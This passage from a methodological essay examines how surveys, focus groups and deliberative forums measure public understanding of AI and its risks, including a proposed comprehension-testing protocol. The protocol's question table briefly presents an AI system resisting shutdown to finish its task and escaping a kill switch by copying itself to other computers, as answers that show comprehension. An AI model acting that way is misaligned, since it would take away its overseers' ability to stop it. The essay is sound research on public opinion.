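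People can also misread ordinary words. In a British survey, only 21% of respondents said they were confident in their ability to use AI in daily life, yet participants in a public dialogue for the UK government found AI tools easy to use. The government's explanation is that participants took "skills" to mean getting the output they wanted, while the survey had asked about a wider range of abilities.

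A pollster can instead define the terms. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, reports a survey of 2,000 Americans. After reading short descriptions of "expert-level AI" and "superhuman AI", 64% said that companies should never build superhuman AI or should wait until someone has shown that people can control it safely. Defining the terms is better than leaving people to guess, but some respondents may still have taken "superhuman" to include a chess program. The pollster would have to ask them to restate the definition to find out.

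Researchers need a larger sample to learn how common a misreading is. In an older survey, GovAI randomly gave each respondent one of four terms (AI, automation, machine learning or robotics) and asked which technologies used it. A pollster could do the same with "AI", "frontier AI" and "superintelligence", using a list that runs from spam filters to the newest models. If all three groups ticked the same items, the terms would mean much the same to them. Because the pollster would test each item separately, some differences would appear by chance. GovAI ran ten tests and used the Bonferroni correction to account for this. At the usual 5% level, that correction requires each result to have a probability below 0.5% under chance alone.

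### Small samples and group pressure

Eight of Sago's 11 voters in Georgia called themselves supporters of AI. Even if Sago had picked them at random from all such voters, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from 39% to 94%. Lopez (2026), in *Even as anxieties grow under Trump, these swing voters aren't ready*, reports that many of the 12 participants in two North Carolina groups wanted world leaders to regulate AI together, but she rightly points out that this was not a scientific poll.

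A finding is somewhat more credible when many groups produce it. *5 takeaways from a year of listening to swing voters* (Lopez, Liasson and colleagues, 2026) lists broad concern about AI among the lessons of monthly focus groups in swing states. But every participant had switched from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, and one firm, Engagious, ran all the groups, so its habits could have affected them all.

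Small samples are much better at uncovering a misunderstanding than at measuring how common it is. If a share p of people misread a term, the chance that at least one of n interviewees does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 10% of people share a misreading, the chance of hearing it at least once is 65% in 10 interviews and 88% in 20. These figures assume that interviewees are independent and say what they think.

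Focus group participants can influence one another, and each has little time to speak. The three dismissive remarks about losing control of AI in Diffusion's study all came from one session. After one person calls an idea scaremongering, others may find it harder to admit that it frightens them. In a two-hour session with 8 to 12 people, each person gets at most 10 to 15 minutes to speak, and Diffusion's groups also discussed the state of the country and a message about copyright.

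Some pollsters collect people's own words on a larger scale. For Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), 1,087 adults recorded spoken answers to open questions. This captures their vocabulary without group pressure but doesn't allow follow-up questions. YouGov used an AI interviewer to talk to volunteers one at a time. One British man mentioned criminals imitating a child's voice and said he was also concerned about "the potential loss of control". He may have meant control over AI or over his own voice and identity. YouGov quotes the remark under a theme about misuse, and a follow-up question would have shown whether it belonged there.

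### A protocol that tests comprehension

To find out whether the Hugging Face story helps people understand loss of control or only alarms them, a researcher could begin with about 20 cognitive interviews and rewrite her account of the incident until most interviewees could restate it correctly.

Next, she would recruit 16 groups of six and toss a coin to decide which eight hear about the incident. The other eight hear company leaders' warnings of the same length. Both scripts briefly explain why a system might resist shutdown and what the main objection is. Before anyone speaks, each participant writes down answers to questions such as these:

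| Question | Answer that shows comprehension | Answer that suggests a misunderstanding |
|---|---|---|
| Why might a capable AI system resist being switched off? | It can't finish its task if it isn't running. | It would be afraid or angry. |
| What film or story does this remind you of, and where does the comparison fail? | The computer in *2001*, but a real system need not be conscious. | *The Terminator*, and it doesn't fail. |
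| When might a company's kill switch not work? | When someone has copied the system onto other computers. | Never, because off is off. |
| What would a sensible critic say? | Future AI may be a tool with no drives of its own. | Only people paid by AI companies disagree. |

The moderator then leads a discussion without correcting anyone or mentioning a film. If participants are using dials, she stops the recording wherever the average reading jumps and asks them to restate the last sentence. Afterwards, participants answer the questions again in private, so the researcher can see how the discussion changed their answers. Two graders score all the answers without knowing which script each participant heard or how worried that participant was. Participants rate their concern and their support for a kill switch only after answering the written questions.

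People in the same group influence one another, so 96 participants provide less information than 96 separate interviews would. With m people in each group and a correlation of r between members' scores,

effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)r]

If r is 0.1, the 96 people's answers after the discussion carry as much information as 64 independent answers. The study would then have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the scripts of about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large. Using the answers people wrote before the discussion, it could detect a difference of about 0.6.

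A week later, an interviewer phones all the participants and asks for the same explanations without reading them the script again. Some people will probably remember only that an AI "escaped" but still be as worried as they were a week earlier, so the researcher should report concern and comprehension separately.

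## Deliberative forums, where people study and discuss before answering

Deliberative forums give people more time to speak than focus groups do, and balanced material to read, which focus groups usually lack. Participants study arguments for and against a proposal, discuss them in small groups, question specialists and only then give their opinion, usually after a day or a weekend. Like people who follow the news, they meet the same ideas several times, but they also have to discuss them. If repeated exposure can produce accurate understanding, it should do so in these forums. Some organisers test what participants know before and after.

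No published deliberative poll or citizens' assembly appears to have focused mainly on extinction or loss of control. The forums on AI have dealt with chatbots, AI agents and AI in public services. They are good evidence about how people learn about AI, but only indirect evidence about how people understand catastrophic risk.

### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll in the 1980s. *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes the poll's goal as revealing what a representative sample of the public would think about an issue if people had the time and resources to consider it more deeply.

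One of the largest forums on AI took place over a weekend in October 2023. Meta, the owner of Facebook, ran it with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that the polling firm YouGov first surveyed about 16,300 adults in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and 5,476 of them said they were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of them and kept the other 1,502 as a control group, which would answer the survey twice without deliberating.

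An advisory committee vetted briefing materials that set out 38 policy proposals, with arguments for and against. Participants received these materials and then discussed the proposals in small groups by video. Software moderated the discussions by keeping a queue of speakers, prompting people who hadn't spoken and intervening when someone was uncivil. Each group agreed on questions for panels of experts with competing views, who answered them in sessions for all the groups. Afterward, 1,545 participants and 1,108 members of the control group took the second survey.

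The control group shows how much opinion would have moved anyway:

effect of the forum = participants' change − control group's change

One proposal was that chatbots should use people's past conversations to improve the service, even without telling them. American participants' average support for this fell by 0.96 points on a 0-to-10 scale. Support also fell by 0.37 points in the control group, so the forum accounts for a drop of about 0.6 points.

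A citizens' assembly is usually smaller and longer. Its members are chosen by lottery, may meet over several weekends, and write their own recommendations instead of only rating other people's proposals. This gives them more say over the options, but without a control group, researchers can't tell how much of any change in members' views came from the assembly. Online consultations can reach many people cheaply, but participants often just vote on short statements and may never talk to one another.

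### What participants learned

The 2023 forum included five factual questions about chatbots. The table shows the average share of correct answers before and after the weekend, and the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact. It also shows the number of proposals on which participants' ratings changed significantly more or less than the control group's.

| Country | Correct answers, average | AI has a positive impact | Proposals with a significant effect, out of 36 |
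|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 30% → 34% | 78% → 82% | 7 |
| Germany | 36% → 48% | 56% → 61% | 8 |
| Spain | 35% → 45% | 66% → 75% | 11 |
| United States | 41% → 50% | 50% → 54% | 4 |

Brazilians became more positive about AI by about as much as Germans did, but their knowledge scores rose only a third as much. With only four countries to compare, this could be a coincidence, but it is a reason not to treat a change of opinion as a sign of learning.

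As scores rose on questions with a single right answer, "don't know" answers fell. Chang and colleagues suggest that participants were learning new things rather than correcting false beliefs. But people who have just spent a weekend discussing chatbots may also be more willing to guess, which would raise their scores.

Guessing alone can't explain the largest gain. Among Germans, the share who knew what it means for a chatbot to have "hallucinations" rose from 39.5% to 60%. If all the other 60.5% had first answered "don't know" and then picked at random among four options, the share of correct answers would have risen by about 15 points, not 20.5. Guessing could account for the gains of about 5 points on some other questions.

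American participants' score on the same question rose from 34% to 50%. In the Searchlight survey, 51% of Americans got a similar question right without attending a forum, or about 35% after the correction for guessing. The comparison is rough because the questions and samples differed, but one weekend of study may have taught people more about this than two years of ordinary contact with chatbots.

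Even so, only 37% of the American participants could identify an accurate definition of how chatbots work after the weekend, up from 30%. The table of knowledge scores omits the control group, so some of the gain may have come from taking the test twice or from AI news that month.

The policy ratings offer better evidence of comprehension. Compared with the control group, support for using past conversations without telling the user fell in all four countries, significantly in three. When the proposal said that users would be informed and could see and delete their chat history, support rose in all four, again significantly in three. Participants evidently noticed the safeguard and judged the proposals by it. There is no comparable evidence for the respondents who agreed that AI should have an off switch.

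With 36 proposals and a 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about two significant effects per country. If the tests were independent, there would be a 10% chance of four or more, so the American results as a whole are weak. The Spanish results are much harder to attribute to chance.

### Later forums

In October 2024, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a forum on AI agents in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. The lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) reports nearly 900 participants and a control group of 1,033. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses the lab, reports that participants in several countries saw much more benefit in AI afterwards. They understood some facts about AI better, but still found the more technical ones, such as hallucinations,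 difficult.

Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* reports a notable rise in correct answers to factual questions after participants discussed the technology. Support for letting users choose and update what an AI agent remembers rose by 17.9%, the largest increase for any proposal. Support fell for agents acting on their own without disclosing it.

A third forum, in November 2025, brought together 503 people from the United States and India. Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta as partners. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones, but were open to those if, for example, the user had to approve the final step. The discussions "underscored the need for better public understanding" of agents. The announcement describes participants' opinions in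 some detail but gives no knowledge scores.

A national deliberative poll in October 2025 came closest of these forums to addressing frontier regulation. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed proposals in Colorado's consumer AI law, with control groups of 273 and 67 respectively. The law regulates predictive systems that make decisions about people in areas such as jobs, housing and healthcare. It does not regulate generative AI, so participants had no reason to discuss whether a frontier model might escape its makers' control.

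### A large change of opinion with no knowledge test

Norwegian researchers held two one-day deliberative polls in June and September 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Participants discussed whether public agencies should use AI to help settle refugees, decide which people on sick leave to call to a meeting about returning to work, and decide which prisoners to parole. *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), the supplement to the study, compares 118 people who answered after deliberating with 89 controls.

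Relative to the controls, support for the three uses rose by 0.85 to 1.0 points on a seven-point scale, which is a lot for one day. The average participant went from slightly opposing the parole use (3.6, where 4 is neutral) to slightly supporting it (4.5).

Participants' ratings of their own knowledge of AI also rose by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, while the controls' ratings hardly changed. But nobody tested the participants' knowledge or asked them to explain it. In experiments by Fernbach and colleagues, people rated their understanding of a policy lower after having to explain it.

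*Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* presents its result in the abstract as experimental evidence of a link between knowledge and support. The experiment shows that the forum raised support, but it can't show that knowledge was the reason, because participants also met experts, heard other people's opinions and spent a day treating AI in public services as a practical question.

*Deliberation and AI Optimism*, by Arnesen, Tai and Serban, treats as established that deliberative polling can make people more optimistic about AI. The experiments with warnings about extinction mostly made people less optimistic. The difference in subject most likely explains the different results. Someone who spends a weekend discussing chatbots and sick leave learns about uses that may help her and safeguards against misuse. A forum that spent the same time on loss of control might well leave people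 more worried, though they could learn just as much.

Accurate information can also reassure people. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, reports from its own deliberative research that people adjust their level of concern when they hear what has been done about the risks of AI in public services. It adds that they will probably see through empty assurances.

### Consultations and public dialogues

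In June 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation that works on public input into AI, asked 1,000 Americans about AI's risks. OpenAI agreed to consider and respond to the results. In the study, *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), participants completed a sentence about making AI safe for the public or ranked possible endings to it. A website showed them two statements at a time, asked which they preferred, and scored each statement by its wins and losses.

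The organisers wrote 92 of the 136 statements and participants wrote 44, but the top five were all by participants. The highest-ranked statement was that people should "understand fully" what AI systems are and how they work, because relying on something they don't understand "is a huge concern". The lowest-ranked was a call to get rid of regulations and let AI "run wild".

The Collective Intelligence Project concluded that people care more about good governance than about any specific risk. That may be true, but this format favours statements that almost nobody would reject. The fourth-highest-ranked statement was that AI should help people and not hurt them, and a statement about one particular danger would be unlikely to rank higher, even among people who feared that danger. Nobody tested participants' knowledge, and only six people later discussed their views at a roundtable with OpenAI.

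The organisation's later Global Dialogues have included a round on AI agents. It announced that round and its part in the 2025 industry forum in *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*. Neither project focused on catastrophe.

In another set of online dialogues, participants answered the same question before and after several activities. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) reports that the share who thought the public had useful insights on how AI assistants should answer difficult questions rose every time. So did support for a policy after people evaluated its clauses one by one. The paper calls this basic evidence that participation changed people's minds. It is hardly evidence of learning, though, because people who have just been asked for advice have an obvious reason to think such advice is useful.

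A workshop on AI regulation in Taiwan in December 2024 also measured opinions before and after discussion. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports that 30% of participants changed their answer on whether the market should deal with AI's effects on industry, and interprets this as a sign of entrenched opinion. One participant reported learning a lot about other people's positions and concerns, a useful kind of knowledge that the factual quizzes in the other forums would not have measured.

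Britain's public dialogues are closer to long focus groups. *AI Skills for Life and Work* (Seaman, Bellamy and Radukic, 2026) describes one in which 45 people spent about 13.5 hours discussing AI at home, at work and in areas such as health and education. Throughout, participants were unsure which of the products they used involved AI. They could recognise it in Spotify's "AI DJ" but did not know whether auto-tuned songs counted. They still had strong views on keeping people in control of AI in schools and hospitals, which suggests that people can form considered opinions about a technology without being sure what it includes.

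### What lasts a year

The effects of deliberation might last longer than those of a persuasive message, because people have to recall arguments and use them.

The best test comes from climate policy. In 2021, the research organisation NORC drew 962 participants and 661 controls from a probability-based panel of Americans for a forum called America in One Room: Climate and Energy. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* reports that participants' views changed significantly on 66 of 72 issues. Almost all the changes were towards doing more about climate change, among Republicans as well as Democrats. Democrats also became more supportive of new nuclear power plants, while a majority of Republicans stayed wary of phasing out oil and gas by 2050.

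The organisers surveyed both groups again a year later, close to the midterm elections, partly to see whether participants would connect their policy priorities with their votes. They had reason to expect an effect, because an earlier face-to-face national forum had influenced how participants intended to vote in a presidential election a year afterwards. The organisers attribute that influence to greater civic engagement. Other researchers found that serving on a jury that reached a verdict also indirectly affected later voting.

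A deliberative forum can still affect participants a year later, but the lasting effect may not be a better understanding of the subject. A participant may keep following politics and voting on climate policy long after she has forgotten how a carbon tax works. The organisers would have to repeat the knowledge questions to find out whether she still understands it.

None of the AI forums seems to have published a survey of its participants taken months afterwards. Organisers already have contact details for both participants and controls, so a second round of five factual questions would cost little.

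### Who sets the options

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that participants in a deliberative poll debate a restricted set of options defined in advance. A forum can therefore treat every proposal on its agenda fairly and still leave out one that many people want. The paper also objects that the result is the will of a hypothetical public, since the real public has not deliberated.

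The AI forums illustrate the first problem. Before the vote in the 2023 risk consultation, the organisers removed statements they could not act on, including one that said humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL". That was reasonable for a project meant to advise OpenAI on safety tests, but it excluded an opinion with real support, since about a fifth of likely voters in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey preferred a temporary ban on more powerful systems.

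Organisers reply that outsiders check the material. Academics and non-profit organisations, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, vetted the briefing for the 2025 industry forum, and some also answered participants' questions. Participants come up with these questions themselves, so they can raise something the briefing missed.

These safeguards help, but they can't establish that a briefing was neutral. The climate organisers say they did not aim to move people in any particular direction, yet nearly all the movement went one way. That may be because the evidence supports that direction or because the briefing was slanted. Organisers could test this by having two teams with opposing views each write a briefing, then randomly assigning groups to one or the other. If participants reached similar views with either briefing, the choice of author would matter less than critics fear.

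### Who turns up

The Norwegian researchers could compare participants with non-participants unusually well because they had official records on all 24,001 people in their random draw. The 207 who took part were similar to the rest in income and gender, but 61% had higher education, compared with 36% of non-participants, and 81% had voted in the last national election, compared with 69%. Adjusting for age, gender and county made essentially no difference to the results, but the researchers did not adjust for education, where the gap was largest.

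Participants in Meta's 2023 forum came from YouGov's opt-in panels, and fewer than one in ten of those surveyed took part. Chang and colleagues describe the participants as highly representative and weighted the results by age, gender and education. This weighting cannot correct for bias from participants being unusually willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots.

Different completion rates also weaken the comparison with the control group. About 39% of the people invited attended and finished, whereas 74% of the controls completed the second survey, so the participants were probably keener than the controls. In Germany, the two groups differed significantly on 13 of 36 proposals before anyone had deliberated. The organisers reply that most of these gaps were small. Subtracting each group's starting point removes any constant difference between the groups, but not a difference in how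 readily they change their minds.

Fishkin and his colleagues also argue that deliberative forums should be compared with ordinary politics, because a good random sample is likely to be more representative than the people who vote in a low-turnout election.

### Company money

Technology companies have an interest in how the public sees AI, and participants in most of the forums Meta backed became more positive about it. Meta also chose the four countries for the 2023 forum. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* says the guiding questions for the 2025 forum were how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. Neither question addresses whether companies should build more capable agents at all.

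Meta says that working with Stanford on design and execution helps limit bias. The results offer some support for this, because participants turned against chatbots using people's conversations without telling them, a practice that a company might have preferred.

The Research Council of Norway paid for the Norwegian forums, according to NORCE's *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?*, and support for AI rose there too, so company money isn't needed to produce that result. However, Stanford was a partner in that project as well, so the comparison can't rule out an effect from how its lab runs forums. The sponsor's choice of subject probably matters more than any pressure on the wording.

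### Whether forums can reach the whole public

A deliberative poll changes the views of its participants but of almost nobody else. The political theorist Cristina Lafont asks why people who did not take part should accept the participants' conclusions. Fishkin and his colleagues answer that the sample shows what everybody would think under good conditions, and that news coverage can bring the participants' reasons to a wider audience.

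Their more ambitious answer is to let many more people deliberate. The Stanford platform can in theory run any number of groups of about ten at once, because software moderates them. Participants rate the software at least as highly as human moderators. In the climate forum, each speaker had 45 seconds at a time, which is long enough to explain why a capable AI system might resist being switched off, but perhaps not to answer a good objection.

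*Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) found that people are less willing to take part in a discussion when they learn that AI will help run it, and that the effect depends on how they feel about AI. This could be a particular problem for forums about the dangers of AI, because the people who worry about them most may stay away.

Forums also reach too few people to raise public understanding much. If one American adult in a hundred attended a forum and gained as much as the 2023 participants did, the public's average score would rise by about a tenth of a percentage point. Most people would most likely hear about the forum through the media, such as on the radio, rather than attend.
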